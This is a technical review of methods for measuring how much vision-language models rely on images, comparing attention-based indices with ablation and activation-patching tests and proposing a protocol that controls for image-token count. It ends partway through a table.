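
Removing the whole image requires no correction for the number of tokens, because every model loses all of it, whether it was encoded as 32 tokens or 2,880. The effect is $f(I,Q) - f(Q)$, the output with the image and question minus the output with the question alone.

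Removing a single token takes away less of the image when a model uses more tokens. One token is 0.17% of the image in a model with 576 image tokens and 0.03% in a model with 2,880. If the effects of tokens add up, removing the average token from the second model has a fifth of the effect it has in the first, even when both models depend on the image equally.

Multiplying by the token count would correct this if effects added up, but often they don't. If a model can read a road sign from any one of the five tokens that cover it, removing each token alone has no effect, so the five effects sum to zero. If it needs all five, removing any one has the same effect as removing them all, so the sum is five times the joint effect. Dividing an image into more tokens makes neighbouring tokens more alike, so the first case probably becomes more common.

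Image tokens can be highly redundant. When Wu and colleagues dropped a random 90% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens, accuracy on MMMU-Pro fell only from 33.2% to 30.3%.

A partial test is fairer if it removes the same area of the image from every model. A tenth of the image is about 58 tokens in one model and 288 in the other. It is best to hide the pixels before the encoder processes them.

### Which heads carry the image?

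Kim and colleagues tested ten models from four families: LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, InternVL2.5 and Qwen2-VL. Each model had to name the main object in a photograph in one word. The prompt gave no hint of the answer, so the model had to get it from the image. They used 200 photographs whose main object the model had named correctly.

When attention heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B were cut off from the image one at a time, no single head explained more than 5% of the effect in 80% of cases. Either many heads each contribute a little, or other heads compensate when one is cut off, which researchers call self-repair.

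To get around self-repair, Kim and colleagues cut off a random 75% of the heads at once, repeated this 10,000 times for each photograph, and fitted a linear model to the results:

$$\hat{\pi}(x) = b + \sum_n \theta_n x_n$$

Here $x_n$ is 1 if head $n$ has access to the image and 0 if it does not. The output $\pi$ is the logit of the right answer, rescaled to be 0 when all heads are cut off from the image and 1 when none are. The coefficient $\theta_n$ is the contribution of head $n$. The fit explained 77% to 92% of the variance, depending on the model.

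Kim and colleagues found no significant correlation between a head's contribution and its summed image attention. In the LLaVA models, many early heads gave the image a lot of attention but contributed almost nothing. Bi and colleagues found that early heads mattered most when they masked whole heads, but the two results are compatible because masking a whole head also removes its processing of text. Kim and colleagues' result also fits Kadir and Sonntag's finding that the 100 heads with the most image attention mattered no more than random sets of heads.

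The method blocks a head's access to the whole image, so it does not need a correction for token count. LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, which share a language model but differ several-fold in the number of image tokens, had similar patterns of important heads. But the contributions $\theta$ can't be used to tell which of two models relies on the image more overall, because the output runs from 0 to 1 in every model. They only describe how the effect is distributed among the heads within each model.

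Kim and colleagues also counted how many heads were enough to raise $\pi$ above 0.8, and how many they had to cut off to lower it below 0.2. The second number was much larger, and the gap grew with model size. Larger models seem to have more spare heads, so cutting off the same number of heads in a small model and a large one will tend to understate the large model's reliance.

Attention did better at identifying individual image tokens. Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure on the LLaVA models, this time removing random sets of image tokens. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the correlation between a token's contribution and its attention was 0.70. They had weighted the attention from each head by the head's measured contribution and from each text position by the position's measured effect, which leaves out heads that attend to the image without using it. A plain average over heads would probably do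 worse. The correlation still leaves about half of the variance unexplained. Many tokens with high attention had little effect, and some of these were probably attention sinks.

Attention can also show what a head does in one model family but not in another. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) gave five models pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour this strawberry is or what colour strawberries usually are. A small set of heads was necessary for answering from memory. Silencing them switched 68% to 96% of the answers about the usual colour to the colour in the picture, but changed at most 7.5% of the answers about the picture.

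In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the heads that Lietzow and colleagues identified gave the image 19 to 24 percentage points more attention when the question was about it. In PaliGemma, the heads mattered just as much, but their attention to the image was about equally high for both questions. Someone who compared only the shifts in attention would wrongly conclude that PaliGemma's heads do not respond to the change of question.

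### Testing the MDI against image removal

Wu and colleagues checked their index, MDI, against image removal. They sorted MMMU-Pro questions by LLaVA-1.5-7B's MDI on each one, divided them into five equal groups, and measured accuracy in each group with the image and with all image tokens removed.

| Group | MDI | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.7 to 1.8 | 15% | 20% |
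| Highest fifth | 6.0 to 15.6 | 30% | 10% |

Removing the image mattered most in the group with the highest MDI. It should have mattered least there if a high MDI meant that the model was relying on the text.

In the highest group, the model lost two thirds of its accuracy without the picture, so it was clearly using the picture, however little attention each image token received. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model misallocates its attention, giving the image the least weight on the questions where it is most useful. It is safer to conclude that the MDI does not measure reliance. Wu and colleagues' conclusion also assumes that more attention to the image would have produced more right answers, which the experiment did not test.

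Another task provides some evidence of this kind. In *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026) showed models a picture with a caption that contradicted it, and asked for the spatial relation in each. LLaVA-OneVision-7B attended mostly to the caption, even while describing the picture. The researchers then boosted attention to the picture as the model began to state the picture's relation, and to the caption as it began to state the caption's. The share of cases with both answers right rose from 21.3% to 49.8%. When they instead boosted attention to the picture throughout the response, the share fell to 8.6%. Misallocated attention can therefore reduce accuracy, but the problem here was timing, which the MDI would not detect because it averages over all generated tokens.

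Text length may also explain part of the MDI result. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 tokens for every picture, so the image token count can't be responsible, but the number of text tokens varies. If the indifferent head gives the start token 1,000 times the attention of an ordinary token, and the start token counts as text, its MDI is about 17 with 60 other text tokens and 6.6 with 176. Short questions would therefore tend to fall in the highest MDI group, and answering them may also depend more on the picture. Comparing questions of equal length would test this.

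The groups may also be very small. All four accuracies are multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 questions per group. If so, the highest group answered four fewer questions correctly without the image, and the lowest group answered one more. Wu and colleagues advise caution because the test covers one model and one benchmark.

### Does sharp attention mean a reliable answer?

Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, found almost no correlation between how concentrated a model's attention is and whether its answer is correct, although people who look at attention maps often assume that a model focused on one spot has found its evidence and is likely to be right. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B, measuring the entropy of the attention over the image and the number of separate clusters in the map for 3,090 examples.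 The correlation with correctness was −0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for clusters.

The entropy is not corrected for the number of image tokens, so pooling three models mixes differences in token count with differences in focus. A correction probably wouldn't change the conclusion, because within each model the attention features explained at most 8% of the variance in correctness.

Mann and colleagues then hid the 30% of image patches that received the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma. Both models therefore rely on some of the information in those patches, even though the shape of the attention map barely predicts whether they will interpret it correctly. Hiding a random 30% as well would show how much of the loss occurs because the high-attention patches matter more than others.

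Other parts of the model predicted correctness much better than attention did. A simple classifier that reads LLaVA-1.5's hidden state at one layer ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one 96% of the time. A classifier trained on attention from all 32 layers did so 73% of the time, where chance is 50%.

However, whether an answer is correct is a separate question from whether the model relied on the image. A model can concentrate its attention on a dog's neck and still miss the collar, or correctly answer that the dog has one without using the image. The near-zero correlations rule out sharp attention as a sign that an answer is right, but sharp attention could still correlate with greater reliance on the image.

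### Visual information that arrives through the text

Most attention scores miss visual information that reaches the answer position through the question tokens.

In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) found this indirect route in InternVL2-76B. They gave it 80 photographs with the prompt "describe the image". The prompt made up less than 5% of the tokens but received more than 60% of the attention from the generated words. This gives text an AEI of over 12, which would normally count as strong text dominance.

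Kaduri and colleagues then blocked the generated words from attending to the image in every layer. The model still named many of the main objects. They compared the objects it named with those in its original description using an F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match. The score was 0.4, but the AI judge's imperfect matching limits it to about 0.8 in practice. When they blocked the prompt from attending to the image instead, the F1 score fell to zero.

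The words "describe the image" say nothing about any particular picture, so their representations must have come to contain a summary of it in earlier layers. Some of the attention counted as text attention was therefore retrieving visual content. Not all of it was doing so, because the prompt group seems to include every token that is neither image nor output, and so probably includes an attention sink.

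Salazar and colleagues measured both routes in Qwen3-VL-4B. The table shows the change in accuracy on natural photographs, in percentage points.

| Task | Whole image removed | Answer position blocked from image | Question blocked from image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | −88.3 | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relation between two objects | −58.7 | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Position of an object in the picture | −33.0 | +3.6 | −18.3 |

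In the middle column, the answer position's total attention to the image is exactly zero in every head and layer. Any index based on that attention would imply that the model ignores the image, yet accuracy hardly changes.

Knocking out a route tests whether a model can answer without it, but the model may normally use a route it can do without. To find out which route the model uses, Salazar and colleagues took pairs of pictures with the same question but different right answers. They ran the model on the first picture while replacing the hidden states at the text positions with those from the second. If the answer then matches the second picture, the model must be reading visual information from the text positions. The answers matched in 91% of cases for relations between objects, but in only 3% for naming an object.

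Qwen3-VL-4B therefore normally names objects by reading the image directly, but blocking that route does not hurt its performance because the model then uses the route through the text. The usual route also depends on the details of the task. For the position of an object, the model read from the text in 90% of cases with photographs, but in none with simple coloured shapes. Listing the possible answers in the prompt shifted object naming towards the text route.

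This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. Kim and colleagues, who studied object naming, found no significant flow of image information into the question tokens. The information went directly to the last token of the prompt and the tokens just before it, which mark the start of the model's turn. Keeping image access for only those tokens preserved 98% of the effect in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 82% in Qwen2-VL-7B. Even in this direct case, measuring only at the last position would miss part of the flow.

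Gupta, Xu and colleagues compared the effect of direct attention to an object with the object's total effect, using questions that required Qwen2.5-VL-3B to find the object. To measure the total effect, they replaced the object's hidden states with the average image token from the same picture. When the model had originally answered correctly, this lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.975 at the most sensitive layer, which cuts a typical probability to 38% of its original value. Blocking attention from the answer position to the object lowered the log-probability by only 0.074, which leaves 93% of the original probability. They blocked attention in one layer at a time, so the answer position could still attend to the object in other layers, and the true contribution of direct attention may be larger.

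Attention to the image can mislead when comparing models, because two models may depend on the image equally but move its content into the text positions at different depths. The model that moves it earlier will have less image attention at the answer position. Measuring attention from every text position after the image reduces this problem but still can't show how much of the information the model uses.

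### How thorough is the block?

Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi asked four models to name the fruit in a picture and then solve an unrelated arithmetic puzzle. Just before the model named the fruit, they blocked attention to the image in two ways. "Lazy" blocking applies only to the position that is producing the next word. "Total" blocking applies to every position after the image, so that no text can pass on visual information. The table shows the percentage of fruits named correctly.

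| Blocking | LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| Lazy | 6.4 | 33.4 | 36.1 | 46.7 |
| Total | 31.1 | 15.0 | 37.3 | 28.5 |

The puzzle contains no information about the fruit, so all four models can get its name only from the picture. Even so, under lazy blocking, the smaller LLaVA-OneVision model seems to rely on the image most and Qwen2.5-VL-7B least. Under total blocking, LLaVA-OneVision-7B seems to rely on it most and Qwen2.5-VL-3B least. The differences in the last row mostly reflect how the models behave without the image.

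LLaVA-OneVision-7B often guessed apple or banana, which is sometimes right. The 0.5B version borrowed nouns from the puzzle and answered, for example, that the fruit was money. Qwen2.5-VL-7B often denied that there was a fruit. Both Qwen models sometimes recovered after the block, for example by answering that the fruit was not oranges but a close-up of oranges, which the AI judge counted as right. LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B did worse under the milder block because it more often denied that there was a fruit or borrowed a noun from the puzzle, and those answers are always wrong.

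The same study blocked the first token of the input, which received about 30% of the attention in one LLaVA-OneVision-7B example. Accuracy did not fall, which is the expected result if that token is an attention sink. Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi define blocking as setting weights to zero after the softmax, which leaves the other weights unchanged. This may be why their models kept working, whereas LLaVA-1.5-7B broke down when Kang and colleagues moved weight from sinks to image tokens in every head.

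### Objections to ablation

Ablation can put a model into a state it never encountered in training, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar state rather than the missing evidence. For this reason, Kim and colleagues replace vectors with averages instead of zeros. Gupta, Xu and colleagues repeated their analysis with zeros as a check. Most of the results they report held up, but on questions with two answer choices, a difference between right and wrong answers became significant. Averages are not entirely natural either, since no real photograph produces the average of 100 others. Swapping in another photograph meets the objection best because every input is then ordinary.

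A second objection is that wrong answers can also depend on the picture, which led Parcalabescu and Frank to design a score that ignores accuracy. One version of ALBEF in their tests classified every correct caption as false. Its accuracy on those captions was zero and could not fall, but they could still compute an attribution score for it.

The MDI test has the same problem. In the lowest group, accuracy was 15% with the image and 20% without it. Those accuracies are consistent with the model changing one answer in twenty, or changing all of them, whether from one wrong answer to another or between right and wrong. Counting how many answers change, or measuring how far the probabilities of all the answers move, would show which happened. Either measurement would answer the objection while still using ablation, and neither requires Shapley values.

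The third difficulty is that models express their answers on different scales. Suppose removing the image lowers the log-odds of the right answer by 2 in two models. The first starts at log-odds of 4, so its probability falls from 98% to 88%. The second starts at 1, so its probability falls from 73% to 27%. The two models rely on the image equally if the drop is measured in log-odds, but the second relies on it more if the drop is measured in probability.

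Accuracy has a similar problem because the score with the image and the score expected from guessing both vary. Removing the image lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy by 59 percentage points on relations between objects and 33 on positions. Without the image, the model scored 26% and 23%, about what it would get by guessing among four directions, so it lost practically all the benefit of the image in both tasks. The drop was smaller for positions only because the model was less accurate on them to begin with, so it doesn't show that relations depend more on the image. It therefore helps to give every model the same answer options and to report accuracy with and without the image as well as the difference.

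### Closed models

Researchers can't block attention or replace keys in a model they can only reach through a company's service. Mann and colleagues say this is why they could not extend their study to closed models such as GPT-4V. Researchers can still delete the picture, swap it or hide part of it. They can test the effect of removing the whole picture without knowing how many tokens the model uses for it, which the company may not disclose.

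Lietzow and colleagues' pictures of recoloured objects would suit such a test, since the behavioural part needs only pictures and answers. They asked five models what colour an object usually is. With an ordinary picture, all five were right more than 90% of the time. With a recoloured picture, accuracy fell to 18% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 56% in the 7B version, because the models reported the colour shown. The picture clearly affected the answer, even though the question didn't require it.

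If a service returns only text, without probabilities, a researcher can ask the same question many times and count the answers, though this is less precise. With 100 repetitions, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the researcher could easily miss a small effect of the image on a single question.

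## How can the effect of token count be separated from other differences between models?

Two vision-language models rarely differ in token count alone. LLaVA-NeXT uses several times as many image tokens as LLaVA-1.5, but it also receives higher-resolution images and was trained on different data. Qwen3-VL differs from LLaVA-1.5 in its image encoder and language model as well. Any of these differences could change how much attention the image gets.

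Training can change how much attention a model gives to an image even when the token count stays the same. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) compares the ordinary LLaVA-1.5-7B with a version trained only on the answer words for which the picture was most informative. Both versions have the same architecture, but the retrained one gave the image a larger share of attention in every layer. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (2025) suggests that a language model may attend to image tokens earlier if its weights are updated during multimodal training than if they stay frozen.

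Adding a second model to a study doesn't isolate the effect of token count. In *Look on Demand*, Zhang and colleagues worried that their attention results for Qwen3-VL might depend on how strongly the Qwen models compress images, so they repeated the measurement on LLaVA-1.6-7B, which has no comparable compression. In both models, text tokens got more attention per token than image tokens. The second model makes the finding more general, but it can't show the effect of compression, because the two models also differ in nearly everything else.

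Better designs change the count and keep as much else as possible the same. They are listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Design | What stays the same | What changes along with the count |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating tokens | weights, content | positions, familiarity of the input |
| Dropping tokens | weights, resolution | which content remains |
| Merging tokens without retraining | weights, area covered | detail, familiarity of the input |
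| Resizing the picture | weights, area covered | resolution |
| One model trained at several counts | weights, and resolution in some designs | detail per token |
| Matched training runs | starting weights, training data | detail per token, learned weights |

### Repeating tokens

Wu and colleagues kept the text fixed and gave three models, which handle audio, time series and graphs, one, five or ten copies of the non-text tokens. They did not repeat image tokens. They computed the MDI, the attention per text token divided by the attention per non-text token. The table shows the MDI in the last two layers.

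| Model | 1 copy | 5 copies | 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio-7B (audio) | 1.16 | 6.73 | 8.70 |
| ChatTS-14B (time series) | 3.52 | 9.28 | 16.25 |
| GraphGPT-7B (graphs) | 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.35 |

One proposed explanation for the rise in MDI is attention dilution, in which each token gets less attention because more tokens share it. Dilution can't explain the rise within a single head, because the number of tokens cancels out of the MDI.

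Averaging over heads can raise the MDI even when no scores change, as the earlier example with two heads showed. In that case, extra copies can't lower the total non-text attention in any head, so the text attention can't rise. With five copies, the non-text attention per token falls to no less than a fifth of its original value, so the averaged MDI can rise at most fivefold. The MDI rose 2.6-fold for time series and about 3.5-fold for graphs, both within this limit. For audio it rose 5.8-fold, so something else must have changed.

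Part of the audio result may come from a mismatch in the data. The appendix gives an average of about 123 audio tokens for the early and middle layers but 80 for the last two, although the same recordings should produce the same number of tokens in every layer. Average output length also rises from about 7 tokens to 20. So the late-layer figure for one copy may come from a different set of recordings.

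Total attention can be calculated for the other two models, because Wu and colleagues compute the AEI from average totals. Multiplying the AEI for text by the text's token share gives the text's total. By this calculation, the time series received 8% of the attention with one copy, 11% with five and 12% with ten. The graphs received 14%, 19% and 19%. So the repeated data received slightly more attention in total, while the MDI rose 4.6-fold for time series and almost sevenfold for graphs. Text already received 86% of GraphGPT's attention with one copy, and about 81% with ten, although Wu and colleagues describe the model as becoming text-dominant when its MDI passes 1.

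These totals rose much less than they would in a single head with fixed scores, where ten copies would have taken the time series from 8% to 45%. Averaging may explain some of the difference, but the scores themselves probably changed too. Copies sit at new positions in the sequence, and most models adjust attention scores for the distance between tokens. A later copy can also attend to earlier ones, so its hidden state diverges from theirs after the first layer. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that repetition may disturb position encoding and layer normalisation. Probably none of the models had seen one input repeated ten times in training, either.

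The design would be more informative if the copies kept the position numbers of the originals and the study reported the log-odds of non-text against text attention in each head. If the pre-softmax scores did not change, the log-odds would rise by ln 5 ≈ 1.61 with five copies and by ln 10 ≈ 2.30 with ten. LLaVA-1.5 would be a convenient model for testing this with images, since five copies of its 576 tokens make 2,880, the usual figure for LLaVA-NeXT.

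### Dropping tokens

Wu and colleagues removed half, three quarters or nine tenths of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens, either at random or by informed choice, and measured accuracy on MMMU-Pro. The informed method in the table, FasterVLM, keeps the tokens that get the most attention from the image encoder's summary vector.

| Tokens removed | Late MDI, random | Late MDI, informed | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, informed |
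|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.63 | 15.63 | 33.23% | 33.23% |
| 50% | 8.98 | 8.84 | 31.30% | 33.30% |
| 75% | 5.74 | 5.77 | 31.79% | 33.58% |
| 90% | 3.49 | 3.46 | 30.29% | 33.70% |

At each level of removal, the two methods give almost the same MDI, but their accuracies differ by about 2 to 3.5 points. The MDI follows the number of tokens and does not reflect the difference in what they contain. The 13-billion-parameter model shows the same pattern. With 90% of tokens removed, random choice gives an MDI of 3.78 and an accuracy of 31.5%, while informed choice gives an MDI of 3.68 and an accuracy of 34.3%.

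An MDI of about 3.5 with 58 image tokens left implies that the image's total share of attention fell from 28% to between 12% and 15%. Wu and colleagues interpret the lower MDI as a better balance between image and text, but one could just as well call the change a shift towards text.

They also tested FastV, which removes tokens partway through the language model according to the attention they receive there. The first two layers should therefore still have all 576 tokens and an MDI near 1.91. But the table gives an MDI of 0.79 with 90% of the tokens removed, close to the values for methods that remove tokens before the language model. Either the removal also affected the earlier layers during generation, or the calculation left out the removed tokens. Such a study needs to state which tokens it counts in each layer.

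The same number of remaining tokens can hold very different content. *AgilePruner* (Baek, Song et al., 2026) compared methods that each keep 64 tokens. The diversity of those tokens, measured by effective rank (roughly the number of independent directions their vectors span), ranged from 10.9 for one method to 21.8 for another. When LLaVA-1.5-7B described photographs from 64 tokens chosen for diversity, 57.4% of its captions mentioned an object that wasn't there. When three quarters of the selection was based on attention instead, 45.2% did, but the captions also mentioned fewer of the objects that were there (70.5% instead of 76.4%).

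Selecting tokens by attention also doesn't always find the relevant content. *Rethinking Visual Token Reduction in LVLMs Under Cross-Modal Misalignment* (Xu, Wang and colleagues) found that when LLaVA-1.5-7B kept the image tokens that received the most attention from the text, the kept tokens clustered at the bottom of the picture whatever the question. The model reads image tokens row by row, so the bottom row comes last, closest to the text. Ranking tokens by attention from other image tokens gave better accuracy on all four benchmarks when the model kept 192 tokens, and the advantage generally grew when it kept only 128 or 64.

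What "removing 90%" means also depends on the method. Liu and colleagues blocked LLaVA-1.5's text from attending to selected image tokens, but they point out that the other image tokens could still attend to the blocked ones. Pruning prevents both the text and the other image tokens from attending to the removed tokens, although some of the removed content survives in the vectors of neighbouring patches.

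Shanbhag and colleagues ran the complementary experiment, keeping the token count fixed while replacing a few image tokens with text tokens of matching meaning at the same positions. Attention to those positions rose in the early, middle and late layers of both PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-2B, while attention to the remaining image tokens changed little. At least part of the extra attention each text token receives is therefore not due to the number of image tokens.

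### Merging tokens and resizing the picture

Merging averages neighbouring tokens, so it covers the whole image without having to choose which tokens to keep, but it gives the language model vectors it was not trained on. *Matryoshka Multimodal Models* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of this by averaging LLaVA-NeXT's tokens down to smaller grids, once without retraining and once after training the model on averaged tokens. The table shows accuracy on MMBench.

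| Tokens per tile | Averaging without retraining | Averaging after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 576 | 67.2% | 68.0% |
| 144 | 61.7% | 69.5% |
| 36 | 50.8% | 68.6% |
| 9 | 45.5% | 67.4% |
| 1 | 19.3% | 63.0% |

With 36 tokens per tile, nearly all of the accuracy loss comes from unfamiliar input, since the model does slightly better after retraining than it did with the full 576. A researcher who merged tokens without retraining could easily mistake the collapse in accuracy for evidence that the model needs many tokens. Attention measured without retraining would be just as hard to interpret.

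Models with a variable token count avoid this problem because they were trained with several counts. For example, according to *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), every Gemma 4 model with a separate image encoder accepts the same five budgets, from 70 to 1,120 tokens. But changing the budget also resizes the image. Google explains that the encoder divides the resized image into patches and averages each three-by-three block into one token, so a budget of 70 allows up to 630 patches and a budget of 1,120 allows up to 10,080. The largest budget therefore allows sixteen times as many pixels as the smallest, as well as sixteen times as many tokens, and either could cause an increase in attention.

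A researcher can separate the effect of token count from that of image detail by shrinking a picture and then enlarging it again. In Qwen3-VL, a picture shrunk to 512 by 512 pixels produces 256 tokens. Enlarging it to 1,024 by 1,024 produces 1,024 tokens but adds no detail, so comparing these two versions comes close to isolating the effect of token count. Comparing the enlarged picture with a sharp original at 1,024 by 1,024 shows the effect of detail at a fixed token count. The enlarged picture is blurry, but training data includes many blurry pictures.

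Changing the token budget can also change which text fits in a sliding attention window. In the earlier test of Gemma 4 at two budgets, the text before the image fit in the window only at the smaller budget, where it received much of the attention. Restricting the analysis to layers without a sliding window would avoid this.

### Models trained at several counts

Cai and colleagues' retrained model is one of two early models built to run at several token counts with a single set of weights. For each training image, they averaged the encoder's 24 by 24 grid down to 12 by 12, 6 by 6, 3 by 3 and a single token, and trained on the average loss over all five versions. The encoder's input resolution is the same at every token count, so each token summarises a larger area of the image when there are fewer tokens.

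The design can also vary resolution separately. With nine tiles and an overview at 144 tokens each, LLaVA-NeXT has 1,440 image tokens. With four tiles and an overview at 576 tokens each, it has 2,880 tokens but fewer pixels. The nine-tile layout scored 64.7% on TextVQA and 70.6% on DocVQA, and the four-tile layout scored 63.1% and 72.6%. Halving the tokens while adding pixels made little difference to accuracy, although the model had only trained on the four-tile layout.

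Hu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Matryoshka Query Transformer for Large Vision-Language Models*, trained a single model, MQT-LLaVA, that can run with any number of image tokens up to 256. The model condenses an image into learned queries, as BLIP-2 does with 32, but in each training step the researchers kept only the first $m$ queries, with $m$ a random even number. The model's average score over 11 benchmarks was 59.4 with 256 tokens, 58.3 with 64, 56.1 with 16 and 49.0 with 2.

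No published study appears to have measured attention weights, or the effect of removing the image, across the token counts of either model. The closest evidence is a set of maps that Hu and colleagues made with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to highlight the areas of an image that influence an output. For a photograph of a desk, the highlighted area covers the monitor with 8 tokens and the monitor, keyboard and phone with 256. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model concentrates on broad concepts when it has few tokens and adds local detail when it has many. This evidence is thin because each map belongs to one randomly chosen token, there are only a few photographs, and the maps don't measure how much the image as a whole contributed.

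Cai and colleagues have released their models, so the missing experiment is feasible. It would involve running one model on the same pictures and questions at 1, 9, 36, 144 and 576 image tokens, and recording the attention in each head and the accuracy with and without the picture. The model has the same heads at every token count, so each head's log-odds of attending to the image can be compared across counts. If coarse and fine tokens receive similar scores before the softmax, the log-odds should rise by ln 16 ≈ 2.77 in every head from 36 to 576 tokens.

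### Matched training runs

A model trained at five counts may have learned to treat them all alike. To find out how a model adapts to one count, researchers need separate training runs that differ only in that count. As a baseline, Cai and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT separately at each of the five counts for one epoch. Accuracy on TextVQA was 64.5% with 576 tokens per tile, 58.2% with 36 and 38.4% with one. The model trained at all five counts scored within 1.5 percentage points of these figures.

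These runs could show whether training keeps the scores or the total attention constant as the token count grows. All five runs started from the same weights, so a head in the 36-token model corresponds to the same head in the 576-token model. If their log-odds differ by less than 2.77, either the larger tokens receive higher scores or training has partly offset the effect of the count. Measuring the starting model on the 36-token input before fine-tuning would help distinguish these explanations.

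*Scaling Capability in Token Space* provides a second set of runs. Li and colleagues trained a base model with 256 image tokens, then fine-tuned it on a tenth of the data at other counts from 1 to 768. Scores on most benchmarks rose steadily with the logarithm of the count. The language model's weights stayed frozen throughout, so any change in its attention would have to come from the tokens it received. The design has two drawbacks for attention research. The base model's longer training at 256 tokens may favour counts near that number, and a fusion module mixes the question into the image tokens before they reach the language model, so attention to those tokens is partly attention to text.

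The most recent case is *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026), which presents a model that turns text, images and video into vectors for search. The researchers trained versions with 70 and with 140 tokens per video frame, then tested them at several token budgets. Video scores fell when the budget rose from 280 to 560 tokens per frame. They suggest that attention was diluted, but they did not measure it. Sequence length is at least as plausible an explanation. The model was trained on sequences of at most 8,192 positions, and a video of 32 frames at 560 tokens each, plus two markers per frame, fills 17,984.

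None of the three studies reports attention weights or an image-removal test. Studies with the strongest designs have so far reported only benchmark scores, and all the attention measurements come from studies with weaker designs.

### A protocol for comparing two models

A fair comparison can start with designs that need no training. A researcher can run two models on the same pictures and questions, each at four or five token counts that include the other model's normal count, and then plot the attention metric against the number of tokens that actually entered the language model.

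The number of image tokens can differ from the token budget a model is set to. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) lists 64, 121, 256, 529 and 1,089 tokens for Gemma 4, which are the largest square grids that fit within Google's five budgets. Qwen3-VL makes one token from each 32 by 32 pixel block, so square images of the right sizes produce the same counts.

| Image tokens | Gemma 4 budget | Side of the picture in Gemma 4 | Side of the picture in Qwen3-VL |
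|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 70 | 384 pixels | 256 pixels |
| 121 | 140 | 528 pixels | 352 pixels |
| 256 | 280 | 768 pixels | 512 pixels |
| 529 | 560 | 1,104 pixels | 736 pixels |
| 1,089 | 1,120 | 1,584 pixels | 1,056 pixels |

With the same number of image tokens, Gemma 4 receives 2.25 times as many pixels as Qwen3-VL, because each of its tokens covers 48 by 48 pixels rather than 32 by 32. Shrinking every image to the Qwen3-VL size before giving it to either model removes that advantage.

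For each head, the attention curve has a simple summary:

$$\ln\frac{A}{1-A} = a + b \ln M$$

Here $A$ is the summed image attention and $M$ is the number of image tokens, with the text held constant. A slope $b$ of 1 means that the head's scores do not change with the token count, and a slope of 0 means that its total attention to the image does not change. Earlier sections treated these two cases as assumptions, but here the slope can be measured. It should be fitted for each head before averaging, because attention averaged over heads can have a slope below 1 even when every head has a slope of exactly 1.

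Suppose a head in one model gives the image 40% of its attention at the model's normal count of 576 image tokens, and a head in another model gives it 60% at 2,880. If the second head has a slope of 0.5, its share at 576 tokens is also 40%, so the token count explains the whole difference. If its slope is 0, its share at 576 tokens is still 60%, and the token count explains none of the difference.

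Comparing models at matched token counts shows how they treat image tokens, while comparing them at their normal counts shows how they behave as people use them. A study should report both comparisons and record the setting it calls normal, because defaults can change and can differ between images and video. For example, the change to Gemma 4 that lucianommartins proposed would raise the default for images to 1,120 tokens but leave video at 70 per frame. If the curves of two models cross, neither has higher image attention at every count, so a claim about which is higher has to state the count.

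At every token count, the researcher should also compare the model's output with and without the image. The output without the image doesn't depend on the token count, so it needs measuring only once. If the researcher swaps in another image instead, it should have the same dimensions so that it produces the same number of tokens. Removing the image also helps to interpret accuracy that barely changes with token count. In the tests by Cai and colleagues, accuracy on ScienceQA was 72.5% with 576 tokens per tile and 71.2% with one. One token may be enough for these questions, or the model may be able to answer most of them without the image, and measuring accuracy with no image would show which.

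If attention to the image rises with the token count while the effect of removal stays the same, the rise is not evidence that the model relies more on the image. If both rise, the extra tokens probably carried detail that the model used. The removal test also works on some closed models that let users choose the token count, such as Gemini, whose interface offers 280, 560 or 1,120 tokens per image.

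### Do larger models rely more on the image?

A claim from November 2026 is an example of what the protocol would catch. In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2026) measured attention in eight models while the models generated long answers to questions about images. For each generated token, they took the highest image attention across all heads and layers, then averaged these maxima over questions. The maxima tended to be higher in larger models, which they say suggests that larger models rely more on visual evidence.

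Token count probably does not confound comparisons within the Qwen3-VL family, because the models tested, with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, all divide images by the same rule. The memory measurements for video are consistent with this. Keeping video tokens out of the last five layers gave the same maximum memory saving in all four models, 0.233 GiB on one video benchmark and 0.244 GiB on the other, as expected if each model received the same number of tokens. Comparisons with the InternVL3.5 and Molmo2 models in the study lack this control.

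The maximum image attention across heads tends to be higher in a model with more heads, even if the heads themselves are no different. The 2B model has 448 heads, the 4B and 8B models have 1,152 each, and the 32B model has 4,096. Suppose the log-odds of image attention follow the same normal distribution in every model, with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and that heads are independent. The highest image attention would then be around 82% in the 2B model, 87% in the 4B and 8B models, and 92% in the 32B model. Sammani and Deligiannis also plotted the average over all heads and layers, which does not have this bias, but they base the claim about size on the maximum.

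They did run a removal test, though for a different purpose, deleting all image tokens from the model's memory after it had generated 50 tokens. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy Qwen3-VL lost as a result.

| Benchmark | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
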